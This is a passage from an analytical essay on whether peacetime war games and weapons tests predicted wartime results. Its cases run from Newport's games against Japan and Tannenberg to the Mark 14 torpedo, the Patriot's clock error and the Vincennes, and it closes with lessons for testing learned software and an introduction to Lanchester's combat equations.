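Even if the claim were true, it would be weak evidence that the games could predict a war. Players fought 127 imaginary wars with Japan, so almost any event would have turned up in one of them, whether or not the players had any skill at forecasting. A 1929 game included an October landing in the Philippines, and the Navy made one in October 1944. But other games had the fleet arriving in the first weeks of the war, and nothing in the files showed that the 1929 game was more credible than the others.

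Nimitz had made a more modest claim on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor. He told that year's graduates that the college had strengthened and regularised their reasoning, so that they could work separately and still reach decisions that fitted a common plan. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel similarly argues that the interwar games succeeded as experience that gave officers useful habits of mind, not as tools for prediction. This view fits the evidence better than Nimitz's 1960 claim does, though the supply problem is the main exception.

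### Britain, Germany and Russia before 1914

The most famous story of an ignored warning comes from Russia. As Caffrey tells it, two Russian generals played out an invasion of East Prussia in a war game in April 1914. Their armies split up to go around a region of lakes, and the German players screened one and destroyed the other. Four months later the same generals carried out the same plan, and the Germans destroyed the southern army near Tannenberg.

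Halstead rejects nearly all of this in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*. The game, held in Kiev, opened with a German attack on the Russian First Army while the Second was too far away to help. The First Army came close to defeat and recovered only because the scenario moved three German corps west to face the British. (In August 1914 the German command moved two corps east.) The two Russian armies were just starting to invade East Prussia when the game ended. The main subject was Austria-Hungary, and the general staff had organised the game to persuade sceptical commanders that its plan was sound.

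Halstead relies on other historians for the Russian and German cases, but those historians worked closely with the archives, and the game's moves are described in detail. Caffrey covers the game in two paragraphs of a survey spanning several centuries. If Halstead is right, the game did not predict Tannenberg, so the Russians had no such prediction to ignore. They did have a different warning, since their own players had nearly lost an army in the north. The game was more accurate about Austria-Hungary. In September 1914 the Russians drove the Austro-Hungarian armies back beyond Lemberg, although they did not encircle them as the players had.

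Britain's 1905 game has a similar legend, repeated in the Ministry of Defence's handbook, that it foresaw the German advance through Belgium. Halstead notes that the organisers wrote the advance into the scenario. They also assumed that the Germans would advance months into the war, use only about seven corps and stay south of the river Meuse. In the game, British and Belgian troops struck the German flank and disrupted the advance. Caffrey reports instead that the Germans destroyed the French army before the British could arrive, but in Halstead's account the French were intact at the end. Afterwards, British planners came to believe that they would have plenty of time and that the Germans would stay south of the Meuse. The planners had mistaken the organisers' assumptions for the game's results, and the beliefs took years to eradicate.

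In 1905 the chief of the German general staff, Alfred von Schlieffen, war-gamed a wide sweep through Belgium against several French responses. The historian Gerhard Gross argues that Schlieffen left out the response he considered most dangerous. Schlieffen also meant the plan for a war against France alone. His successor used it in 1914 against France and Russia together, so the opening campaign did not test the players' prediction.

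*German War Gaming* (Vego, 2012) describes another of Schlieffen's 1905 games, in which Germany was on the defensive against Russia, France and Britain. The fighting in the east went almost exactly as it would in 1914, down to some of the Russian mistakes, so this game is probably the first place to look for a prediction of Tannenberg. But the Germans then turned west and forced the French and British to surrender near Liège, which never happened. An account of only the eastern half would make the game seem more accurate than it was.

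The players in the German games before 1914 also did not work through the political consequences of entering Belgium, a gap that both Caffrey and Vego emphasise. When the German army marched in, Belgian civilians wrecked their own railways and the British Empire entered the war.

### German games before the invasion of the Soviet Union

Between November 1940 and February 1941, the German army war-gamed its planned invasion of the Soviet Union several times. In a February game, the players predicted that they would destroy 240 Soviet divisions and that about 60 would remain. According to Caffrey, by early November 1941, the last date the game covered, the Germans had destroyed 248 divisions but still faced 220. Vego gives the same figures, but he cites Caffrey elsewhere and may not be an independent source.

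If the figures are right, the players predicted Soviet losses to within about 3 percent but underestimated the total number of Soviet divisions. They assumed 300 divisions, with 240 lost and 60 remaining. The real total was at least 468, with 248 lost and 220 remaining, because the Soviets raised new divisions after the invasion began. Better combat tables would not have corrected this error, because the game did not include the additional 168 divisions.

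The organisers had made this error hard to catch by having the head of the army's intelligence branch for the Soviet Union, with two aides, play the Soviet side in a December 1940 game. An office that underestimates an enemy in its reports will probably also underestimate him when it plays his side.

The same series of games also produced sound warnings. Players in late 1940 concluded that the German forces would be too weak unless they broke Soviet resistance before reaching a line from Lake Peipus through Minsk to Kiev, and that the army would then need to stop for three weeks to resupply. Two of the army's senior planners, Franz Halder and Friedrich Paulus, spoke of the need for winter clothing around the time of a separate game on supply. This was within three months of the same staff's badly wrong prediction about Soviet strength. Hitler dismissed the concern about clothing because he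 expected to win before winter, and his army then fought through the Russian winter badly unprepared.

### Bombing doctrine and exercises without an opponent

In the 1930s the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that bombers could reach their targets by day without fighters to protect them. Students wrote plans to attack a real place, the faculty chose one plan, and the whole class flew the mission. Caffrey points out that nobody opposed these flights, so the bombers always reached their target, Selma. Each success made the doctrine look stronger, but the flights tested only navigation and timing, not whether unescorted bombers could get past enemy defenses. On 14 October 1943, the Americans sent 291 bombers to Schweinfurt in Germany without escorts for most of the way, and lost 60.

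British planners erred in the other direction. In the late 1930s they expected air attacks to kill about 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war. They had multiplied the casualties per ton of bombs in German raids during the First World War by the tonnage they thought Germany could drop. German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the entire Second World War. The planners' casualty rate came from real combat, but from only a few raids, on people who had no shelters or warning system.

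A German air force game of May 1939 produced better predictions. Its players concluded that Germany could not quickly defeat Britain from the air that year. German bombers lacked the range to reach the west coast ports, and Britain's reporting network would give its fighters time to prepare. The players also expected attacks on those fighters to achieve little and bring heavy losses. By the summer of 1940 Germany had captured French airfields, which greatly reduced the range problem, but its air force still failed to defeat the British fighters. The players had considered what the defenders would do, which the flights to Selma never required, but one good result does not show that doing so is enough to make a game's predictions reliable.

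The US Army's large 1941 exercises in Louisiana had opposing sides, but the umpires still needed rules for deciding which weapons destroyed which. The head of the tank destroyer programme supplied the figures for how deadly these mobile anti-tank guns were. The figures were too high, so the exercises, like the British game of 1905, made an assumption look like a finding. They seemed to prove that tank destroyers worked, and commanders used them too aggressively in their first battles.

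### Results that the organisers overruled

Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy tested its plan to capture the island in a war game. The umpires ruled that American aircraft had sunk two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki reversed the ruling, and the Japanese side won the game. In the battle weeks later, the Americans sank the same two carriers and two others.

Caffrey notes that writers usually cite this as the best example of how not to run a war game, and Ugaki's decision is hard to defend. But it is less clear that the umpires predicted the battle. In the best-known Japanese account, the bombers in the game came from the island's airfield. In the battle, aircraft from the airfield hit none of the carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The game correctly suggested that the carriers were vulnerable while their own aircraft were away, but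 its count of sunken ships was right partly by luck.

Organisers also have less obvious ways to influence results. In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) drew on their experience as players and assessors in the American services' main games to warn of controllers who push a desired outcome, sometimes without realising it, and of scenarios that favour a programme the sponsor wants to fund. In one game the computer models fell so far behind that the lead assessor had to switch to what players called the "make stuff up" model. He used earlier computer runs to estimate the damage from a massive missile attack on American bases, and the estimate somewhat favoured the American side. But he could explain his reasoning the next morning, which was not possible with some of the computer models.

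The best-known modern case, Millennium Challenge 2002, came a year later. This US military exercise cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with some 13,500 participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 American ships. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what he could do next, and he stepped down in protest. The military later admitted in its own report that the controllers had constrained the enemy so much that the outcome was scripted.

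General Peter Pace, then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the restart. He argued that if the American side had stayed dead after the first day, its troops would have learned nothing in the remaining thirteen. That is a fair reason to restart an exercise, but it does not make the second result support for the concepts under test. The exercise represented a war in 2007 that did not take place, so Van Riper's attack cannot be scored against a real outcome. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether his result was right, though it is good evidence of how organisers treat an unwelcome result.

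### Games and forecasts about Vietnam and Ukraine

In 1964 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games about Vietnam, SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64, the second with more senior players. The writer Thomas Allen has implied that they predicted an American defeat, but Caffrey disagreed after reading the declassified reports. In SIGMA II-64 the American side immediately bombed an expanded version of the Joint Chiefs' list of 94 targets and mined North Vietnam's ports. The real bombing campaign began in 1965 and grew gradually, and the United States did not mine the main ports until 1972. Both games also covered only the first several months, too short for American casualties to affect politics at home. The players did not test the policy that failed, so the games cannot count as a prediction of its failure.

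The same problem arose with Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. American officers had tested plans for it in eight tabletop games, and Ukrainian officials later said that war no longer worked the way the games portrayed it. They may well have been right, but Halstead notes that Ukraine did not adopt the plan that came out of the games. Nobody knows how that plan would have done.

The forecasts made before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are easier to score. American intelligence correctly warned that the invasion was coming, but many officials and analysts expected Russia to win quickly. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces failed to take the city and withdrew from the area within six weeks.

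In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien found that analysts had put too much weight on Russia's new equipment and published doctrine, and too little on Ukraine's ability and will to fight. Russia's recent operations in Crimea and Syria had been far smaller and met much weaker opposition, so they were poor evidence of how Russia would perform when invading a large country that fought back.

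Some of the relevant evidence was available in advance. In November 2021 Alex Vershinin, a US Army officer, calculated that Russia had too few trucks to supply its army much more than 90 miles beyond its depots. He was considering a war with NATO, and his calculation is easy to remember now because later events supported it. Still, like the Newport players who gave up on the dash across the Pacific, he reasoned from loads and distances, which are much easier to measure in peacetime than courage or competence.

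The table gives the main source of error in each case, with the evidence as it stands.

| Case | Prediction or finding | What happened | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport, Pacific advance | A quick dash would fail for lack of bases | The Navy advanced in stages | Little error |
| Britain, 1905 | None about Belgium, which was in the scenario | Germany invaded at once, in far greater strength | Planners treated assumptions as results |
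| Russia, April 1914 | The plan would work, after a near-disaster in the north | Victory over Austria-Hungary, disaster at Tannenberg | A scenario that rescued the plan |
| Germany, 1940–41 | About 60 Soviet divisions would remain | 220 remained | Assumed Soviet strength |
| Germany, winter clothing | Troops would need it | They did | Hitler ignored a correct warning |
| American bombing doctrine | Bombers would get through unescorted | Very heavy losses in 1943 | Exercises without an opponent |
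| Midway, 1942 | Two carriers lost | Four carriers lost | An admiral overruled the umpires |
| SIGMA II-64 | Outcome of rapid, heavy bombing | Gradual bombing failed | No valid comparison |
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | 16 American ships lost | No such war | No outcome to compare |
| Forecasts for Ukraine, 2022 | Quick Russian victory | Russia failed to take Kyiv | Judgement of both armies |

### The dispute over what games can prove

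Caffrey thinks war games have produced both "life-saving insights and dangerous mirages", and that the difference is not random. Many of the failures he describes have an identifiable cause, such as a senior officer who overruled an umpire, a missing enemy or a subject that nobody gamed. This suggests the optimistic view that games predict well if people play them honestly and include what matters. His strongest evidence comes from the US Marines. Their early landings in the Pacific, such as Tarawa in 1943, did not go as the prewar games had indicated. After a few real assaults the Marines had corrected their methods, and their games' predictions came so close to the actual casualties and duration that one Marine called it "eerie".

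The next game was very inaccurate because the Japanese had changed their doctrine, while the Marines playing them still followed the old one. The Japanese now aimed to kill as many Americans and cause as much delay as possible on each island. The Marines had presumably played this game as honestly as the accurate ones. Honest play can remove a bias in favour of one's own side, but it cannot show players a decision the enemy has not yet made. The accurate games also came only after several real landings.

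Peter Perla, an influential American writer on war games, was more sceptical about numbers. In a 1986 guide that Logel quotes, he wrote that games are of little use for producing rigorous, quantitative measures to objectively prove or disprove a tactical or technical theory. He valued them for the decisions people make in them, and wanted analysts to combine them with other research. One reason for caution is that if two teams play the same scenario and one loses three carriers and the other none, the difference may come from the plan, the players or the dice. Large games are too expensive to repeat often enough to find out. Vego reports that the German officers of the 1930s held a similar view, regarding the outcome of a single game as one example and never as proof that an idea was correct.

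Perla's view seems closer to the truth for a game's final result, such as who won or how many ships sank. It is less convincing for simple constraints that a game forces people to notice. The Newport players did not need many repetitions to discover that a fleet 4,767 miles from its dockyards would wear out. The game only drew their attention to the problem, though, and the evidence came from measurements of fuel, distance and repair, which they could check separately.

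The most helpful figure would be a base rate, the share of peacetime predictions that turned out right, but nobody has one because nobody has counted all the games. The famous cases are selected by outcome, so ten celebrated successes might come from 12 games or from 12,000. Many records are also gone. The German general staff burned most or all copies of its deployment plans each year, and the documents that Gross used for Schlieffen's test of his plan survived only by chance in the participants' private papers.

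Even the surviving stories are unreliable data. Caffrey and Halstead disagree about who was winning at the end of the British game of 1905. Caffrey also writes that a Japanese government institute gamed a world war in August 1941 and predicted an Axis victory, but well-known Japanese accounts say the institute's young officials concluded that summer that Japan would lose. A researcher could count the same event as a bad failure of prediction or as a correct warning that the government ignored, depending on which account they believe.

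A complete count would also have problems. One game yields dozens of predictions, and Schlieffen's defensive game of 1905 would count as right about the east but wrong about the west. Commanders often change their plans because of a game, so a useful warning can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. The cases are also far from independent. Newport's 127 strategic games against Japan preceded only one war with Japan, so for any question about the war as a whole, all their forecasts are tested against the same outcome.

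The Newport files are a reasonable place to start gathering better evidence than anecdotes, because they include the forgettable games along with the famous ones. Researchers who had not been told which games later became famous could list each game's specific predictions about fuel, losses, timing and enemy behaviour, then score them all against the Pacific war. That would give a hit rate for one navy and one war, and might confirm that predictions about supply were more accurate than those about the enemy. For future wars, staffs could write down their predictions and probabilities before each game and keep them sealed. Until somebody does this, assessors cannot use the history of war games to calculate the probability that peacetime results will hold in war.

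## Weapons that had passed peacetime tests before their first combat

Several weapons passed peacetime firing tests and then failed badly in their first war. Weapons ought to be easier to judge than war games, which depend on guesses about what people will do, because makers can fire a weapon repeatedly and measure the results. The enemy had little to do with many of these failures, and engineers eventually found the fault with a test they could have run in peacetime.

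### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. Its secret magnetic exploder was meant to sense a steel hull overhead and set off the warhead under the keel, where ships have no armour. It also had a contact exploder to set off the warhead on impact. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that in the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 of these torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships.

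The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, had tested the Mark 14 torpedo almost entirely with exercise heads, which carried no explosive. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, explains that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. If the torpedo passed under the target ship, the testers recorded a success. But a torpedo running ten feet too deep also passes under the ship, and a camera cannot show whether an exploder would have worked. Matthews counts only two live shots before production began, one of which failed. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

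Cost largely explains why the Mark 14 torpedo had so little live testing before the war. The Naval Undersea Museum puts the development cost of the Mark 14 and two sister torpedoes at a total of $200,000. A single Mark 14 cost about $10,000, so 20 live shots would have used up the whole sum. Submarines had fired more than 800 Mark 14s at the enemy before anyone ran a controlled wartime test of the torpedo's depth.

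The Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep partly because Newport had calibrated its depth control with an exercise head that was lighter than the real warhead. Later histories also describe a subtler fault. The torpedo held its depth by measuring water pressure, but the water rushing past its sensor lowered the pressure there, so the mechanism steered deeper to compensate. A stationary torpedo in a tank showed no error. The same effect distorted the depth recorder in the exercise head, so it gave the same wrong reading as the sensor.

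The magnetic exploder's designers had measured a ship's magnetic field in only one trial, with one cruiser near the equator. The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, so in other waters the exploder could go off as soon as it armed, or as much as 50 feet from the target. The contact exploder worked when a torpedo struck a hull at a slant, but a perfectly aimed torpedo was more likely to be a dud, because a square hit bent the firing pin before it could set off the charge.

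Each fault in the torpedoes hid the next. While torpedoes ran too deep, they passed under their targets, so the contact exploder had nothing to hit and the failure looked like bad aim. When crews set them to run shallower, more of them exploded early. While the magnetic exploder was setting off warheads short of the target, the contact exploder was seldom properly tested. Suppose each of three faults independently stops 70 percent of torpedoes. With all three present, 2.7 percent work. Fixing one raises this to 9 percent, so a submarine that fires 20 torpedoes would go from an average of about 0.5 that work to about two, and its captain might put the difference down to luck. Fixing the second raises it to 30 percent, and the weapon becomes reliable only when the third is fixed too.

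The US Navy took about 21 months of war to find and fix the faults in its submarine torpedoes. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through fishing nets and found that they ran 11 feet too deep on average. The torpedo station at Newport conceded the fault on 1 August. The magnetic exploder stayed in use until 24 June 1943, when Admiral Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch it off. The next month the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large tanker and then fired 12 more torpedoes at it, one at a time, but none exploded. On 31 August Lockwood's crews fired three torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii, recovered the one that failed to explode and took it apart. They also dropped dummy warheads from a crane, and by October they had a firing pin that worked.

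None of these tests required combat. They came late partly because the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. According to a staff officer who was there, an expert the bureau sent to Pearl Harbor found no fault in the crews' procedures but still blamed the crews in his report. In early 1944 the bureau's chief wrote that much of the wartime work should have been done years earlier, and ordered that every new torpedo device be tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

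### Japan's live-fire tests

The Japanese navy fired its torpedoes at real target ships before the war, and Cox credits those tests for the torpedoes' reliability. The navy developed its Type 93, which burned its fuel in compressed oxygen, from the early 1920s until 1935, and the work caused several accidental explosions. The Type 93 could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, while American crews usually fired their torpedoes from within 5 nautical miles. In February 1942 it sank two Dutch cruisers in the Java Sea. The crews of most ships it hit later thought they were out of range.

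This is good evidence that live testing helps, but it does not separate the effect of testing from other causes. Cox does not say what share of Japanese torpedoes worked, and the Japanese had also chosen a simpler exploder and a bigger warhead. They trained hard for night torpedo attacks and then fought many of the early battles at night, and a force that can choose how it fights has a much better chance of making its tests representative.

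The live tests, which involved firing at a target ship, also left out the danger that Type 93 torpedoes on deck posed to their own ship during an air attack. At Midway, American aircraft bombed two Japanese heavy cruisers. The *Mogami* had thrown its torpedoes overboard and survived, while the *Mikuma* kept its torpedoes and was destroyed when they exploded.

### Missiles and rifles in Vietnam

American fighters entered the Vietnam War with two main air-to-air missiles. Sparrow homed in on reflections of the fighter's radar, which had to stay on the target, and Sidewinder homed in on engine heat. The hit rates predicted in test reports were 71 percent for Sparrow and 68 percent for Sidewinder. During the bombing campaign of 1965–68, 27 of 340 Sparrows hit (8 percent), as did 29 of 187 Sidewinders (16 percent). These figures come from *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate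 the Battlefield*, an article on the website of CSBA, a Washington defence think tank.

In 1968 the US Navy ordered a review under Captain Frank Ault. The resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (Naval Air Systems Command, 1969), better known as the Ault Report, covered almost 600 missiles that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired in about 560 engagements. It found about one kill for every ten firing attempts, which agrees with the CSBA figures for the two missiles combined. For Sparrow, it also broke a successful shot into stages and estimated the chance of success at each.

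| Stage | New missiles in the Navy's production monitoring tests | Fleet missiles fired in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar control and missile guidance work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All of these | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The bottom row is the product of the four stages in each column. Most of the fall from 57 to 13 percent came before any enemy was involved. Missiles that had been through the fleet's storage, handling and repeated flights worked less than half as often as new ones, mainly because of problems with the radar control system and the guidance. The fleet firings took place during the war, so their results weren't available before it, but the navy could have run similar trials in peacetime.

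Combat hardly changed how well the guidance and the fuze performed. The biggest drop was in the crews' performance, from 96 to 68 percent. The designers had optimised the missiles for a large bomber flying high and straight, but pilots over Vietnam were shooting at small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. The cockpit computer could not properly calculate when such a target was within the missile's limits, so pilots judged by eye. They often had to identify the target by eye too, which lost much of Sparrow's range advantage. When experienced pilots later flew mock fights on an instrumented range in California, they took about half of their simulated shots outside the missile's limits. Here too, a peacetime trial could reproduce a good part of the wartime failure once the target manoeuvred as an enemy would.

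A quarter of the missile's motors failed to fire in combat. Engineers had adapted the missile, originally built to slide off a rail, so that the aircraft could eject it downwards.

Some of the peacetime tests had produced little evidence. In 1964 an Air Force squadron in Florida scheduled 46 Sparrow missile shots as part of its evaluation of its new F-4C fighter. It launched only four, and the scoring equipment failed each time, but the squadron's report was still optimistic about the aircraft's missiles.

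Fixing the missiles took much longer than fixing the torpedo. CSBA gives hit rates of 11 percent for Sparrow and 19 percent for Sidewinder in 1972–73, after several modifications and the opening of the fighter weapons school that the Ault Report had recommended. Newer versions reached 51 and 67 percent in the 1991 Gulf War, although the Iraqi air force also put up less resistance.

The early M16 rifle did well in trials with one kind of gunpowder. In 1964 the US Army began supplying ammunition with another, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue. Rifles using the new powder often exceeded the limit on rate of fire, so the Army let the manufacturer, Colt, use the old powder in acceptance tests. Soldiers in Vietnam received the new powder, and many of their rifles jammed. The rifles also jammed because their chambers had no chrome lining to resist corrosion and many soldiers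 had no cleaning kit. But acceptance tests with the old powder could not have revealed the new powder's effect, no matter how many rifles Colt tested.

### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A US Army battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was guarding the area but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

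The Patriot's designers expected it to protect forces in Europe from Soviet aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and to run for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. At Dhahran it faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5 and had been running for more than 100 hours.

After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and looked only at that part of the sky, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 1/10 to get seconds. In binary, 1/10 never ends:

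0.0001100110011001100…

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 ticks, which gives

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO calculated that a Scud's travel in that time produced a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 20 hours the shift was already 137 metres, enough to put the missile outside the gate.

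The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in a 1992 article why the slow clock mattered. Programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the computer was subtracting times that contained different errors. The same error in both times would have nearly cancelled, because the prediction depends on the interval between two radar sightings.

The fault was almost harmless in the conditions the designers had in mind. By the same calculation, after the system had been running for eight hours, its prediction of the position of an aircraft at Mach 2 would be off by only about 18 metres. A tester could have run many realistic European engagements without noticing the fault.

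The Army received a warning on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. The error grew in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent, the point of failure, after 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out, because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and taken at most 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

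### Friendly aircraft in 2003 and an airliner in 1988

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar.

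The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance. SpaceNews reported the board's findings that the Patriots had too much autonomy, that systems for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and that crews could not combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Earlier evidence had shown the fault, but nobody had properly fixed it.

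The scale of the war also mattered, because a failure too rare to show up in an exercise can still kill people when there are enough flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, thousands for every missile that the Patriots engaged. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a tester who watched 1,000 friendly flights under the same conditions would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no shootdown.

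Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking all the aircraft around them had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army had adapted to the threat it faced in 1991, but its crews then had to operate among many friendly aircraft. British investigators also blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification system and an inexperienced American crew who relied heavily on technology, according to The Register (2004).

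The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had made a similar mistake 15 years earlier, on 3 July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had just fought Iranian gunboats in its first combat. The Navy had built the ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, mainly to defend fleets in the open ocean against Soviet attack.

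The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had been climbing inside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that the first official statement had described the plane as diving outside the corridor.

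A reassigned track number may explain why the crew of the *Vincennes* thought the airliner was descending. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. It then matched the airliner to another ship's track, changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, a sailor answered that it was descending at 450 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that this was true of the Navy jet. The captain of the nearby USS *Sides* correctly judged that the contact was an airliner, but he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and did not share his conclusion.

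*The Vincennes incident*, a later study of the inquiry's data, treats the swapped numbers as a possible but unproven cause of the confusion. Officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times before the inquiry's release blamed stress. One said there were "no problems with Aegis", and another said that exercises cannot replicate such stress (*Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*). The two explanations are compatible, because a calm crew with a single aircraft on the screen would probably have noticed the changed number, while a crew under fire was more likely to miss it. Tests that checked only whether the radar tracked aircraft correctly would not have found the problem.

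### Aegis in the Red Sea

Weapons that fail prompt inquiries, so those that work in their first serious test leave a thinner record. Aegis is an exception. Before October 2023, the Navy had tested it for decades, mostly against practice targets, and had used it in combat only a few times, briefly. That month the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in and around the Red Sea with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. On 19 October the destroyer *Carney* shot down a series of drones and cruise missiles over several hours. In January 2025 the Navy reported that its ships had fired nearly 400 munitions in the first 15 months, including about 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 SM-6 missiles and 160 shells from their main guns. It had not reported a hit on any of its warships.

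The Navy's success against Houthi weapons extended to the first anti-ship ballistic missiles used in combat. Much of that success probably came from firing real interceptors at practice targets that flew, reflected radar and manoeuvred in much the same way as many of the Houthi weapons.

The public figures can't be used to calculate an interception rate, because they count what the ships fired. The Navy has not published how many interceptors missed or how many of the attacking weapons would have hit a warship if nobody had fired. If 100 would have hit and the ships stopped them all, the rule of three would support a failure rate below about 3 percent, but only against attacks of this kind. One of the largest, on 9 January 2024, involved 21 drones and missiles, and several American and British ships shared the defence with carrier aircraft. A major navy could launch far more at once, with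 jamming and submarines. Even against the Houthis, the margin was sometimes small. Later that January, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before a close-range gun destroyed it.

The old identification problem also returned in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting. Both aviators ejected and survived. Decades of testing had prepared Aegis well for hitting targets, but less well for identifying them.

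### Which test errors apply to software that learns

The torpedo tests with exercise heads and the M16's acceptance tests both used a substitute for what would be used in combat, and developers of learned software can make the same error. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that military programmes had tested software against inaccurate models and skipped tests of the whole system. Developers of a target recogniser may test it on computer-generated images, or test a large model and then compress it to fit a drone's small computer. Engineers could weigh the two torpedo heads and calculate how the difference would affect depth, but they have no comparable way to calculate how a model will respond to the difference between a computer-generated tank and a real one.

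Benign test environments are also a problem for learned software. Repeated flights wore out Sparrow's electronics. A model's parameters do not wear out, but dust and vibration degrade the cameras that feed it, so it receives images unlike those it trained on. Testers can reproduce some of this with worn sensors and smoke. Crowded skies are harder to reproduce, because a rare error may appear only after tens of thousands of friendly flights.

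Testing against cooperative targets is probably a worse problem for learned software than it was for missiles. A pilot could defeat a Sidewinder with a hard turn, and the missile's designers understood why, but the developers of a learned recogniser may not know why camouflage netting fools it. The mock fights in California suggest that letting a skilled opposing team try to defeat the system before anyone approves it would partly remedy this.

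Running for an unusually long time matters less for a model whose parameters stay fixed, since it processes an image in its hundredth hour just as it did in its first. The ordinary software around it still has clocks and memory that can fail as the Patriot's did. Models that keep training in the field do change with use, as do language-model agents that carry a growing record of their earlier work into each new step. Both need tests at least as long as the longest expected mission. One measurement at eight hours was enough to predict the Patriot's failure at 20 because the error grew linearly, but testers have no reason to expect such a simple pattern from a learned system.

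Stress affects people who use learned software, just as it affected the crew of the *Vincennes*. *Patriot Wars* (2017), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends the Patriot's history as a source of lessons for more autonomous weapons, and the lesson about operators applies with little change. A frightened operator with seconds to decide may accept a confident label without checking it, and has even less chance of working out why a learned model produced it. Tests that put tired crews in front of screens crowded with airliners, friendly jets and gunboats might well expose a confusing track number, but they cannot make the crew believe that a mistake will get them killed.

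## Combat models, physical simulators and artificial data

Engineers can use a simulator to generate the missing data by running a war thousands of times. The results follow from rules that somebody wrote down or fitted to observations, and engineers can compare those rules with reality only in conditions they can observe. If a flight model matches 500 test flights, they have good evidence for it at the speeds and loads of those flights. To use it for a damaged aircraft in combat, they need a separate reason to believe that the same rules apply. That reason is strong for a falling bomb, because gravity and air resistance work the same way in war as in tests, but much weaker for a battalion under fire.

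### Lanchester's equations

A combat model calculates the result of a battle without the human players of a war game. Many such models build on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and a and b the rates at which one member of each puts enemies out of action. The Dupuy Institute (2018), an American organisation that collects data on past battles, describes two forms of the equations. In the first, everyone knows where the enemy is and shifts fire to a new target after each kill, so each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

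dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The quantity aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the battle, because its rate of change is −2abAB + 2abAB = 0. Analysts call this the square law. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors.

In the second form, soldiers know only the general area of the enemy and fire into it. Losses then also depend on how many people are there to be hit:

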